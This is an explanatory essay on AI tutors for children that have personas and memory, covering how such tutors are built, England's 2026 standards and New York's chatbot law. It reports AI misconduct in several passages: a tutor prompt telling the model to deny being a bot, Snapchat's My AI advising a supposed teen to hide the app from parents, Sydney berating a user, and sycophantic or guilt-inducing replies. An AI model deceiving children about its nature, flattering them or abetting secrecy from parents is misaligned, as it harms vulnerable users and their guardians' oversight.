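# AI tutors for children that have a personality and a lasting identity: what safety and oversight require

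## How a tutor with a character and a memory works

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches by conversation. The child types or speaks, and the program answers with a question, a hint, an explanation or a correction. Recent tutors run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Some AI tutors answer in a neutral voice and start afresh each session. Others have a name, a face, a way of talking and a store of notes about the child, so the tutor seems to be the same individual from one session to the next.

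A tutor with a character and a memory is close to a companion program, meaning an AI system that simulates a continuing relationship with a person over many sessions. People who work on children's technology disagree about how close a tutor should come to this. Some want tutors for children to have no personality, and some accept a character if it serves the teaching. Others would keep persistent companions away from minors whatever subject they teach, and still others would leave the decision to parents and make the default settings strict. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on how the tutors work. "Personality" and "memory" refer to several pieces of software, and the operator (the company or body that makes the program available to users) can include some and leave out the rest.

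### The products

Children in 2026 meet these programs in several forms. School tutors are the most closely supervised. Khanmigo, from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, covers most subjects from elementary school to college. A parent who subscribes can give up to ten children access, while pupils in a classroom get it only through their school or district. Reading apps listen to a child read aloud or make up stories with her, often through an animated character. Talking toys are soft or plastic toys that use a language model to hold conversations. Manufacturers widely market them as learning companions or friends, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, although researchers have barely studied how they affect early development.

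Many children take their homework to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Firmino and Vosloo (2025), in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, written for UNICEF, cite 2024 figures showing that seven in ten American teenagers had used a generative AI tool and 15% had turned to one for companionship. Dedicated companion apps let the user choose a face and a temperament. They also remember personal details and message the user first. General chatbots do less of this, but Firmino and Vosloo observe that they increasingly offer companionship features, such as advice on relationships.

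Wren is an invented example of a maths tutor for primary-school children. It is drawn as a small brown bird, speaks quickly and cheerfully, and has a backstory about a nest in the school roof. Nora, who is nine, uses it on a tablet at home and on a laptop at school. Over a term, the operator's software has noted that she adds the bottom numbers when she adds fractions, has a dog called Pickle, and has quarrelled with her friend Jess.

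### How one reply comes about

Nora's worksheet asks for 3/8 + 2/8, and she types 5/16. AI tutors often use three layers to handle an answer like this. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes a tutor for 14- to 16-year-olds in which pupils write into a web page, the operator's server keeps track of the conversation, and that server passes each message to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI runs. Most of what makes Wren recognisable happens on the operator's server.

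The server first checks the message. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, Khan Academy runs every interaction through a moderation service that looks for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, with thresholds the operator can adjust. *EduGuard* (2026), a design for a programming tutor, adds a check meant to support teaching. It detects phrases such as "do my assignment", and a match changes what material the program fetches and how it may answer.

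Next the server searches for relevant notes, because sending the model everything Nora has ever typed would be slow and expensive. Software converts each note and the new message into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the notes whose lists are closest to the message's. A sum in eighths will bring up the note about bottom numbers, and a remark about a bad lunch break will bring up the note about Jess. In *M2A* (2026), the model first determines whether to search, and is instructed to do so when the user mentions events or people that the recent conversation does not cover.

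The server now builds one long text. It starts with the operator's instructions, including the persona (the name, voice, manner and backstory that the program presents to the user). Then it adds the exercise, the retrieved notes, the latest part of the conversation and Nora's new message. The server rebuilds this text at every turn because talking to Nora does not change the model, so the model can only use information about her that the text includes.

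*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. It includes a real example of such instructions, the template that Eedi's platform sent to Google's model. The template opens by telling the model to act as a mathematics tutor with a given name, Claire in the printed example, and to write in a "clipped, Socratic style". The whole persona takes up a few lines of plain English. Before each call, the platform filled in the pupil's first name, the question, the wrong answer, the misconception behind it and a predicted quiz score. The instructions also forbid the model to let pupils know that it is a bot, and a stock reply for rude pupils reminds them that they are speaking to a real person. That was half true in the trial, because a qualified teacher read every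 draft and could change it before it went out, but without the teacher it would be a lie. The researchers had also told pupils that their tutors might rely on AI.

The model generates Wren's reply by continuing the assembled text, one word or part of a word at a time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an account of why a text predictor can sustain a character. Predicting dialogues and novels well requires simulating the people in them, so the first phase of training produces a system that can generate a great many characters. Later training refines one of these, the helpful Assistant. On this account, the user exchanges messages with a character in a generated story, and that character is distinct from the computer system that generates it. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of it. If this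 account is roughly right, Wren is the Assistant playing a bird, with a name and chatter supplied by the operator, and much of its underlying conduct comes from the model developer's training.

The draft then goes through a second set of checks. *EduGuard* has one for claims that the course material does not support and another for replies that give the answer away. A small second model can also screen replies for children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes one trained on 67,899 examples. The paper's criteria for a separate grading model include whether a child of 7 to 11 could understand the response and whether it avoids unsuitable sexual detail. A reply that passes goes to the screen or the loudspeaker.

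### How the notes get written

After the reply, the server saves the exchange, and at some point a language model turns it into notes for later use. The California State Assembly calls this persistent conversational memory. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents*, use four stores. One holds the latest messages word for word, and another holds summaries of longer stretches. A third, long-term store gains a condensed memory after every exchange. The fourth is a profile with headings for name, age, interests, personality traits and tone, which starts empty and is filled in as the user talks, without asking the user to complete it. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) instead keeps short single facts, each with a record of the sessions it came from, and merges related ones once 50 new facts have accumulated.

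Further instructions determine what is worth keeping. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) prints a set evidently written with adults in mind. It calls for detailed memories that include the person's name, "emotional states and reactions", mental health, life events and specific dates. Applied to Nora's chatter, it would turn a grumble into something like this: Nora fell out with her friend Jess on 12 May because Jess sat with someone else at lunch, and Nora felt left out.

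David and Ghosh (2025), in *IntelliCode*, built a very different record, which holds estimates of what the learner has mastered, her misconceptions, a review schedule and signals of engagement. They report results with simulated learners. Such a record could include Nora's trouble with bottom numbers but has no obvious place for Pickle or Jess. A tutor can therefore follow a child's schoolwork for years without keeping notes about her life, and an argument against the personal notes need not apply to the mathematical ones.

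Notes can remain after the conversation they came from is deleted. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, the summary that users can read leaves some things out, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If Wren worked like that, the quarrel with Jess could be stored in the chat log, a note, a summary and the profile, and Nora's parents would have to delete it from each one. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) instead proposes a tutor for under-13s whose session memory expires by default, with parents in control of any remaining logs.

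### The parts of a persistent identity

A persistent identity is a persona that stays recognisably the same across sessions, usually with a memory of the user. Wren's identity has four parts, and the operator can switch off any one and leave the others running.

| Part | What produces it | Wren with only this part off |
|---|---|---|
| Name and voice | A line in the instructions, a drawing, a synthetic voice | Plain text from "the maths tutor", still chatty, still using Nora's notes |
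| Stable manner | Style rules and sample replies, on top of the developer's training | A bird called Wren that writes like an ordinary assistant |
| Memory of the child | Notes, summaries and a profile in the operator's database | The same cheerful bird, meeting Nora for the first time every day |
| Continuity across devices and model versions | One account everywhere, and work to keep the character steady when the model changes | One Wren at home and another at school, each with its own notes |

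In the January 2026 version of its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, England's Department for Education expects products to avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in short, clearly framed role-play that serves a lesson.

The tutor's manner is harder to remove, because deleting the style rules leaves the fairly human manner that the developer trained into the Assistant. It is also harder to keep steady. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, on character training, describes prompting as surprisingly effective but unstable, and a character can gradually stop following its instructions over a long conversation (persona drift).

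In the LearnLM trial, the model was given a name to use and the pupil's name, but no information on past sessions. One supervising teacher missed being able to greet a returning pupil with "Oh Sarah, it's you again." Persona and tone accounted for 19.5% of the changes teachers made to the model's drafts.

Keeping a tutor's identity continuous takes regular maintenance. The GPT-4o tutor for 14- to 16-year-olds can have little continuity because its designers let pupils use it without a login. AI for Education reports that Khan Academy has used several OpenAI models for different tasks, so a single named tutor may run on more than one model. When a developer retires a model, the operator has to recreate the tutor's character on a new one and check that it still behaves properly.

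### One exchange, two versions

With persona and memory off, the tutor might answer Nora's 5/16 with, "Not yet. Draw a bar and cut it into 8 equal parts. Shade 3 parts, then 2 more. How many parts did you shade, and what is the name for one part?" Nora draws the bar, counts five shaded parts and writes 5/8. The program confirms her answer and gives her the next problem.

With every feature on, Wren the bird hops across the screen and says aloud: "Nora! Good to see you. I think the bottom numbers have sneaked in again, like on Tuesday. Say Pickle's biscuit snaps into 8 equal bits. He gets 3, then 2 more. What do we call one bit?" Nora says an eighth, and then 5/8. Wren tells her it is proud of her and asks whether she has made up with Jess.

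The mathematics is the same in both versions, and Nora has to find the answer herself. The mention of Tuesday comes from the record of her schoolwork and helps teach her by showing that the mistake is a habit. Pickle's biscuit comes from a personal note and serves about the same purpose as the bar, though whether it works better needs testing. The question about Jess has nothing to do with fractions. The expression of pride requires no memory, and the operator could remove it without changing anything else.

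If Nora wonders whether Wren gets cold at night, she is engaging in anthropomorphism, which means treating a program as if it had feelings, intentions or personhood. The word also covers designing a program so that people treat it this way, and the line about being proud is an example. Şahin links the tendency to what Piaget called animism, young children's readiness to attribute minds and bodies to lifeless things, and thinks that programs with human-like output may bring out more of it.

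Attachment is an emotional bond in which the child seeks out the program and minds losing it. Psychologists also use the word for the bond between a child and a caregiver, but a bond with a program should be presumed weaker unless evidence shows otherwise. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a character who cannot return it, such as one on television. The term fits Wren a little loosely because, unlike a television character, Wren greets Nora by name and asks about her dog.

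Manipulation influences a person through deception or by exploiting a weakness, while honest influence uses reasons or open incentives. A sticker for ten finished sums is an open incentive. It would be manipulation if Wren drooped its wings and told Nora that her leaving would make it sad. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, gives almost the same sentence as an example of language to keep out of training dialogues. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. Calling 5/16 a brilliant answer would be sycophantic. A press release from the California State Senate on chatbot legislation lists excessive praise and emotionally manipulative output separately, which seems right, since a program can flatter a child without trying to keep her there.

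### Who can see and change what

The model developer has the most control over how a tutor behaves, but sometimes sees the least of how it is used. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out an order of authority in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the company that builds the product, then the user's. Neither the company nor the user can override OpenAI's hard rules. For users under 18, OpenAI adds safeguards on matters such as romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Tone and style are defaults that can be changed, which leaves room for a persona like Wren. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

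OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* bars companies from processing the personal data of children under 13 through its service unless they have set up zero data retention. OpenAI would then keep no transcript of what a nine-year-old wrote. It leaves age-appropriate filters, monitoring and escalation to the operator and reserves the right to audit. Anthropic has similar guidelines for organisations serving minors, which also require them to tell users they are dealing with an AI. A company that ran the Claire instructions on Anthropic's models would break that disclosure rule.

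The operator can see nearly everything and change most of it, including the persona, the choice of model, the notes, the filters and the logs. In *Generative AI*, the Department for Education therefore holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for the whole supply chain, even for standards that only a company further up the chain can meet.

A school picks the product, decides which pupils use it and reads what the operator shows. With Khanmigo, teachers and administrators can read pupils' chat histories, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*, and a teacher can ask for a summary of a named pupil's chats, as AVID Open Access' *Khanmigo as an AI Personal Tutor and Assistant* explains. By contrast, under the English standards in *Generative AI*, teachers should learn how much each pupil engages with the product personally and emotionally, but not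 read the content. A disclosure that points to possible harm should still set off an alert, and high-risk alerts go to the Designated Safeguarding Lead, the person responsible for child protection in the school.

Khan Academy gives parents a dashboard where they can read the chat logs, and its moderation system emails an adult connected to the child's account when it flags a message. OpenAI lets parents manage the memory settings of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. A chat log shows the messages between the child and the character, but not the instructions or the retrieved notes, which stay on the server.

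Nora sees the bird, but she cannot inspect its instructions or check whether a line such as "I missed you" is true. She controls only what she types and whether she comes back. Khan Academy tells every child that adults can read the conversation, and Wren's operator could also show Nora the notes in words she can follow.

Using Wren both at home and at school complicates the chain. Khan Academy warns parents that they may be unable to activate Khanmigo for a child who already belongs to an active classroom. Wren's operator has no such restriction, and if Nora uses one account in both places, a remark she made at home about her classmate Jess can appear in a teacher's summary. Separate accounts would prevent this, but the school's Wren would then have no record of the mistakes Nora made at home, unless the operator shared her schoolwork record between the accounts without sharing the personal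 notes.

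## The case for a tutor without a personality

One way to limit a tutor like Wren is to keep the teaching and remove the bird character. People who favour this accept that a language model can help a child with fractions, but they object to the human-like manner because they think a child cannot reliably discount it. An adult who reads "I'm proud of you" on a screen can remind herself that a program produced the words. Nora may be able to say that Wren is a computer and still respond to it as a friend. If so, reminding her will do little. They therefore want the operator to change how the program talks rather than rely on the child to correct for it.

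Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, made a similar point about people in general in WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human and react emotionally. He was defending a rule that requires companion apps to remind users, at the start and every three hours, that the app is not human. A year later he sponsored a law that restricts the conversation itself.

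### The empathy gap

*'No, Alexa, no!'* (Kurian, 2024), by a researcher on child wellbeing, is the fullest academic argument behind this view. It describes an "empathy gap" in large language models. The models imitate sympathetic conversation well, but they work from statistical patterns in text and do not understand what a child is going through. A reply can sound caring but be badly wrong, especially when the child's situation is unusual.

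A human-like manner makes this more dangerous because children may confide in the program about the kind of trouble it is least able to judge. Kurian cites an experiment in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a small, appealing humanoid robot than to a human interviewer, apparently because they did not expect to get into trouble for it. Other research she cites found that people share more private information with human-like chatbots than with machine-like ones. The program can also steer the conversation towards feelings. In an example from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a user asks what to make for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they feel. Wren's question about Jess does much the same.

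Kurian's title comes from a 2021 incident. A ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and Alexa gave her a dare from the web that involved touching a coin to a live plug. Her mother, who was in the room, shouted, "No, Alexa, no!" Kurian also describes tests of My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, by adults posing as teenagers. When a supposed 13-year-old described a relationship with a 31-year-old stranger, My AI missed the signs of a predatory adult and gave romantic advice. When another tester said that their parents wanted to delete Snapchat, it recommended an honest talk with them, then explained how to move the app to a device they would not know about. Another case is Sydney, an adolescent-sounding persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 it insisted to an adult user that the year was 2022 and told him to stop arguing. Kurian fears that a child would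 take such a reply personally, and cites Sherry Turkle's observation that children interpreted robots' glitches as dislike.

These cases are good evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence that removing the character would close it. Alexa did not run on a large language model at the time, and a voice assistant with no name could have read out the same dare. My AI's bad advice came from misjudging the situation, though its chatty follow-up questions drew out more personal detail. Sydney is the only case where the persona plausibly made the reply itself worse, and that user was an adult. The robot experiment compared a friendly machine with a person, so it cannot show whether children would have disclosed less to a plain machine.

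In the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, Kurian calls AI a potential "incredible ally for children" if developers design it with children's needs in mind, and she does not conclude that children should do without these programs. But she argues that developers have a commercial reason to make chatbots human-like, since attachment keeps users coming back, and that appealing to developers' ethics will not be enough without regulation.

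### What England's Department for Education expects

The Department for Education drew firmer conclusions when it revised its standards, *Generative AI*, on 19 January 2026. Kurian had some influence on them. She advised a government team to help inform the standards, according to *Dr Nomisha Kurian*, a profile from the Cambridge policy centre CSaP. Her 2024 checklist asks whether a program avoids human-like self-descriptions, avoids suggesting emotions or consciousness, and reminds children that it cannot replace human company, and the Department now expects all three.

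The Department expects developers not to create products that imply emotions, consciousness, personhood, agency or identity, and its limits on names, avatars and "I think" follow from this. It wants "I think" replaced with wording that describes what the software does, such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". A name is a problem only if it could give an impression of personhood, identity or agency, so a product can still have a brand. The exception for role-play is narrow. A French tutor could play a shopkeeper for ten minutes and then drop the role, but Wren would not qualify because it is a bird in every lesson.

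The Department also expects products not to cultivate personal relationships with users. Every prompt should stay within the learning task and not invite the child to disclose personal matters or feelings. The Department says phrases such as "You can trust me" could undermine the child's real-world support, and it suggests messages such as "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this".

A product should store what a learner types only if it is directly relevant to supporting her learning or necessary for monitoring. Nora's habit of adding the bottom numbers of fractions clearly meets this test. Her dog's name probably does not, even though using it would improve an example about biscuits. The product could keep a record of her quarrel with Jess only if monitoring required it, and the operator would then have to restrict access to authorised staff.

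Time limits should apply by default. The program first advises a break, and at the hard limit it ends the session and blocks further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. The program should not change how it responds when a child tries to end a conversation, so a bird character should not act sad when the child leaves. These rules suit a classroom better than a home, since Nora would have no teacher with her at six in the evening. The same document restricts full answers and manipulative tactics.

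Pupils contributed to the revision through a set of dialogues called *Have Your Say*, which Connected by Data wrote up. Slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2025) present pupils' views alongside the new standards. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, written for the same organisation that wrote up the dialogues, Davies (2026) calls them a powerful mandate from students. That may be true of the new sections as a whole, but it does not show that pupils asked for tutors without names. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, gave a different reason. She wanted "to get ahead of emerging harms" and mentioned high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between conversational AI and self-harm (Chantler-Hicks, *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*).

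The standards are guidance, and breaking them is not in itself an offence. They are addressed mainly to suppliers, but schools may use them to assess products, so much of their effect will come from schools refusing to buy products that don't meet them. In several parts, *Generative AI* lists laws that a supplier could comply with by meeting the standards, but it lists none in the part on emotional and social development. The standards do not cover a tutor sold only to parents for use at home.

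### New York's twelve prohibitions

New York has put similar limits into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate bill S 9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on media. The Assembly passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

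The sponsors were concerned more with companions than tutors, but they also considered homework. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on an earlier draft, argues that children who use a chatbot for education and later move to personal topics are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet gives no source for this claim, but if it is true, a tutor's usefulness in school subjects contributes to the risk.

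The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Such a system is a "covered AI companion" under the statute even if it wasn't built to provide company, so a maths tutor fits the definition whether or not it has a personality. An operator may provide the prohibited features only to users it has established are 18 or older. The operator of a tutor for primary-school children cannot meet that condition, and the text has no exception for parental consent.

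There are twelve prohibited features. A feature counts as unsafe if it produces the prohibited output at any point in an interaction.

| Paragraph | What the operator may not provide to a minor | How it could arise with Wren |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Output suggesting that the program is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or feels human emotions | A bird that says it is proud |
| (b) | Output stating or implying a personal relationship, a professional relationship or an authority role | "I'm your tutor" |
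| (c) | Output framed as personal opinion or emotional appeal, even if the user asks for it | "I think you'll love this one" |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | Calling 5/16 a brilliant answer |
| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response | "You seem sad today" |
| (f) | Use of health, wellbeing or personal matters learned from the user over twelve hours ago or in any earlier session | "Have you made up with Jess?" |
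| (g) | Deception of minors about the program's mechanical, non-sentient nature | "My nest was freezing last night" |
| (h) | Any other feature simulating companionship, or deceptive to minors, that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on future rules |
| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or drug or alcohol abuse | A failure of the safety filters |
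| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals or appropriate adults | "Let's keep this between us" |
| (k) | Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails | Chatting on after a filter should have stopped the conversation |
| (l) | Sexually explicit output or child sexual abuse material | A failure of the safety filters |

Paragraph (g) comes closest to the reasoning behind this view. Under the statute's definition, output is deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". An operator cannot defend Wren's nest by showing that most nine-year-olds know it is made up, because the operator has to plan for the child who believes in it.

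The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with any profits from it. A court may also order that unlawfully obtained data, and any algorithm trained on it, be destroyed.

### What remains of the tutor's job

A responsible tutor loses nothing through the bans on secrecy, self-harm and sexual content. Paragraphs (a) to (f) reach further into ordinary teaching.

A human tutor has a professional relationship with a pupil, so a program that calls itself "your tutor" appears to imply one. A program that tells Nora what to do next may also imply authority, although the statute does not define an authority role. The operator can avoid most of this problem by describing the software ("This program gives fraction practice") and presenting tasks without claiming authority over her.

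The ban on opinions matters less in mathematics than in English, because "5/16 is not correct" is a fact, while feedback on writing consists largely of judgements such as "This opening paragraph is dull". Since the statute covers output *framed* as the program's own opinion, a tutor could refer to criteria instead, for example by pointing out that the task asks for evidence and the paragraph contains none. This may even be better feedback, but it is of little use to a pupil who wants to know whether her story is funny.

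If Nora types that she hates fractions, the tutor can respond to that, but it may not ask her, unprompted, whether she is upset. The two jurisdictions' rules could conflict here. The English standards expect a product to detect signs of distress and point the learner to support, but in New York such a message might breach paragraph (e) if the child had not mentioned her feelings. An operator there could send the concern to an adult instead of raising it with the child.

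Memory is the biggest uncertainty. Paragraph (f) covers "matters personal to the user" without defining them. Pickle and Jess are surely personal. A record of wrong answers about fractions might be personal too, or it might be only a school record. The paragraph prohibits *using* the information, so if it covers schoolwork, the tutor could not even choose Thursday's questions based on Tuesday's mistakes.

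New York is also stricter than England on role-play. A program that plays a Parisian shopkeeper generates output suggesting that it is a fictional human character, and the statute has no exception for lessons. New York is more lenient on pronouns, since the signed law does not prohibit "I". A cartoon robot that is openly a machine with no feelings might satisfy paragraph (a), but the English standards would still discourage it as a character with an identity.

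The law has no exemption for education. It exempts customer service, internal business use, and systems made available solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if systems of that last kind cannot respond on other topics. The developer of a tutor that discusses only mathematics might try to rely on that last exemption, though teaching a nine-year-old is not obviously research or technical assistance. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an earlier version, lacked the exemption for research and technical assistance. The state's 2025 companion law is looser and exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*).

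### Vague terms

Business groups criticized earlier drafts of the bill. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, wrote that companies could not tell in advance whether an output simulates companionship or uses personal matters. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) gave the example of a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also noted that the bill had no exemption for education, and argued that the law would hurt poorer pupils most if they use AI in place of a private tutor. The signed text no longer bans first-person pronouns or lets individuals sue, but it still prohibits personal opinions and has no general exemption for education.

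The criticism also comes from outside industry. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Some business groups go further and call the law unconstitutionally vague, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026).

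CCIA overstates its case when it claims that the restrictions would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil. A tutor can still adapt to everything Nora does within a session, and most of the prohibited phrases have a safe equivalent. But the rules on earlier schoolwork are unclear, and with penalties this high a cautious operator may delete its record of that work or leave the state. The attorney general could remove much of the doubt by issuing a rule that a record of answers and mistakes is not a personal matter. England's guidance provides useful detail of this sort, with sample phrases that a developer can test a product against.

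CCIA also thinks the law should protect only children under 13, because a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. This objection has some force, because the argument for removing a tutor's personality depends on how well a child can discount it, and that changes with age. *Are You Real?*, a Children and Screens podcast episode on AI characters, discusses why younger children find it harder to understand that such characters are fictional. Still, My AI's testers posed as teenagers of 13 and 15, so 13 is not an obvious cutoff.

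### Children who personify plain programs

Children may treat a program as a person whatever it is called. Kurian reports that users can engage with a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it is not, and that children are more likely than adults to look for personality and identity in conversational systems. Nora might name the plain tutor herself. If she did, removing the character would have added little safety, and she would have lost whatever help it gave her in learning.

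A tutor's manner probably still affects how far children go in treating it like a person. Kurian reports that people disclose more to human-like chatbots than to machine-like ones, which supports this, although the finding is about people in general and not children in particular. A plain program also avoids adding to what the child invents. If Nora decides that the maths program gets cold at night, nothing on the screen confirms it, whereas Wren's nest was written by the operator.

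Even so, the objection limits what the rules can achieve. A school that adopts a nameless tutor needs to watch for pupils who confide in it, and the Department for Education evidently agrees, since it asks for monitoring as well as a plain style. The studies Kurian cites do not isolate the effects of name, voice and manner in a children's tutor. A better test would give children of the same age two versions of one tutor that differ only in these features, and compare what the children disclose and what they believe about the program.

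### A cold tutor may go unused

A tutor can't help children who avoid it. CCIA warns that the New York bill would remove special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners, and that minors might turn to foreign or underground companion apps instead. It gives no figures for either prediction. Children are probably less likely to avoid the tutor in a classroom, where a teacher can assign it, than at home, where they can open a general chatbot in another tab.

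A cold reply can also harm a child. The University of Cambridge report on talking toys quotes one that ends, "Let me know how you would like to proceed." It warns that a toy that misreads a child's emotions can leave her without comfort from the toy or from an adult. Supporters of tutors without a personality can fairly answer that the toy's friendly appearance led the child to expect comfort. But a distressed child may write to a plain program too, and she needs more than a stock phrase.

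A program can drop its personality without becoming curt. If Wren's reply about Pickle's biscuit were rewritten to follow both sets of rules, it might read: "5/16 comes from adding the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. The same thing happened on Tuesday. Picture a biscuit that snaps into 8 equal bits. Take 3 bits, then 2 more. What do you call one bit?" When Nora gets to 5/8, the program replies: "Correct. The bits stayed eighths, and you counted five of them." If she brings up Jess herself, it could answer: "Falling out with a friend is worth talking over with someone at home or with your teacher. The next question can wait."

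The biscuit remains, but Pickle no longer eats it. The praise now refers to what Nora did and makes no claim about anyone's feelings. The sentence about Tuesday is acceptable in England because it supports her learning. A careful operator in New York would probably cut it until the attorney general explains what counts as personal, and would then have to decide whether the program may keep using the same record to choose her questions.

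## The case for a character that serves the teaching

Many people who design learning programs for children would keep the bird but restrict what it may do. They see a character as a teaching tool, like a hand puppet in a nursery class, and think the danger lies in open-ended friendship. Sonia Tiwari, a researcher who started out designing game characters, told Children and Screens that a character can entertain, teach or inform, and that companionship is only one of the roles a designer can give it.

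Ying Xu, a Harvard researcher who studies how children learn from programs that talk with them, takes a similar position in Children and Screens' *AI's Impact on Children's Social and Cognitive Development*. She thinks AI can teach specific knowledge well, but objects to labelling products "your friend" because this confuses children about what they are talking to. Cynthia Breazeal, who builds social robots at the MIT Media Lab, goes further in Darden's *The Rise of Social Robots*, calling relational AI (technology designed to build relationships with people) "an empathetic, collaborative ally" and not just a tool. The most detailed design rules come from Ello, a company whose tutor teaches reading, language and maths to children aged five to nine. Ello's *AI Safety* (2026) describes the tutor as "a teacher, not a chatbot or a friend".

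Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Ello sells subscriptions, and Tiwari consults for developers. An older author note to Breazeal's *Why social robots will change your life* lists her as founder and chief executive of Jibo, which made a family robot. Xu designs AI tools with the children's producers Sesame Workshop and PBS KIDS, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *Fellow Travelers*. They may still be right about what children need. But a company's description of its own product is a statement of intent until an outsider checks it, and it is most believable where the company admits something unwelcome.

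### What a character might add

Children learned from characters long before software let those characters answer. Elizabeth Adams, a clinical child psychologist and co-founder of Ello, argues in *AI should make it clear what reality is. Never replace it* that half-believing in such characters is a large part of what makes a young child want to learn. Her example is Dora, the cartoon explorer who cups her ear and waits for viewers to call out.

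Because Dora cannot hear children's answers, Xu and PBS KIDS built Elinor, a cartoon bunny that responds to them. Xu explains in The Conversation's *Kids’ cartoon characters that use AI to customize responses help children learn* that Elinor asks a question during a science programme, listens, and replies with feedback or a clue. Speech recognition turns the child's answer into text, and a classifier sorts it into one of several categories. Elinor then gives the reply that the researchers and producers wrote for that category. Xu and Vigil reasoned in *Elinor’s Talking to Me!* that educational video could do more for children, especially those from under-resourced backgrounds, if they could talk with the character while watching.

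Wren and Elinor are less alike than they seem, because people wrote every line Elinor can speak, while a language model composes Wren's lines on the spot. Tiwari points out other differences between AI characters and traditional ones. A parent can flip through a book before buying it, and the book ends, whereas a conversation with an AI character can go on indefinitely. People also tend to remember a favourite character together with the friends or family who shared it, but a child is often alone when talking to an AI character.

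Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit behind *Sesame Street*, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo toy, although its chief executive said, "We could have made a lot of money" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sesame Workshop CEO says you’ll never see an AI-powered Elmo toy*). It has not rejected AI altogether, since its *Helping Children Grow* lists AI design principles for children's products. Still, the history of children's television supports a scripted character more than one that improvises.

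A character might also help a child who is afraid of being wrong. Xu thinks children may feel safer sharing unfinished ideas with an AI because it does not judge them as a person might, though she adds that they may try harder for a parent or teacher they want to impress. Adams reports that children who were too embarrassed to sound out a hard word in front of an adult will try it with Ello. Breazeal's group made Tega, a robot for young children, a fellow learner that sometimes gets answers wrong. But much of this could be because no adult is watching, in which case a plain program would help as much. In *The pros and cons of giving a kids' LLM a personality*, Brown (2025) does credit the character itself with making questions easier for nervous children, but the article cites no test and appears on the site of a company with products to sell.

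Continuity also has a more obvious use. With a record of Tuesday's mistake, Wren can pick a problem that targets the habit behind it. A tutor can keep such a record without having a character, but Brown argues that a character makes the tutor consistent across sessions and that consistency builds trust. LearnerX, a start-up with a tutor in beta testing, separates the record from the character. Its tutor remembers which methods worked and where the child left off, but the child can switch between several personas because the company does not want her to bond with only one.

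Brown also thinks children take a refusal better from a warm character than from a cold system message. If Nora asks for the answers to her whole worksheet, "I won't do these for you, but let's cut up the first biscuit together" is surely easier to accept than "Request declined". But a plain program could use almost the same words, so researchers need to test whether the familiar voice adds anything.

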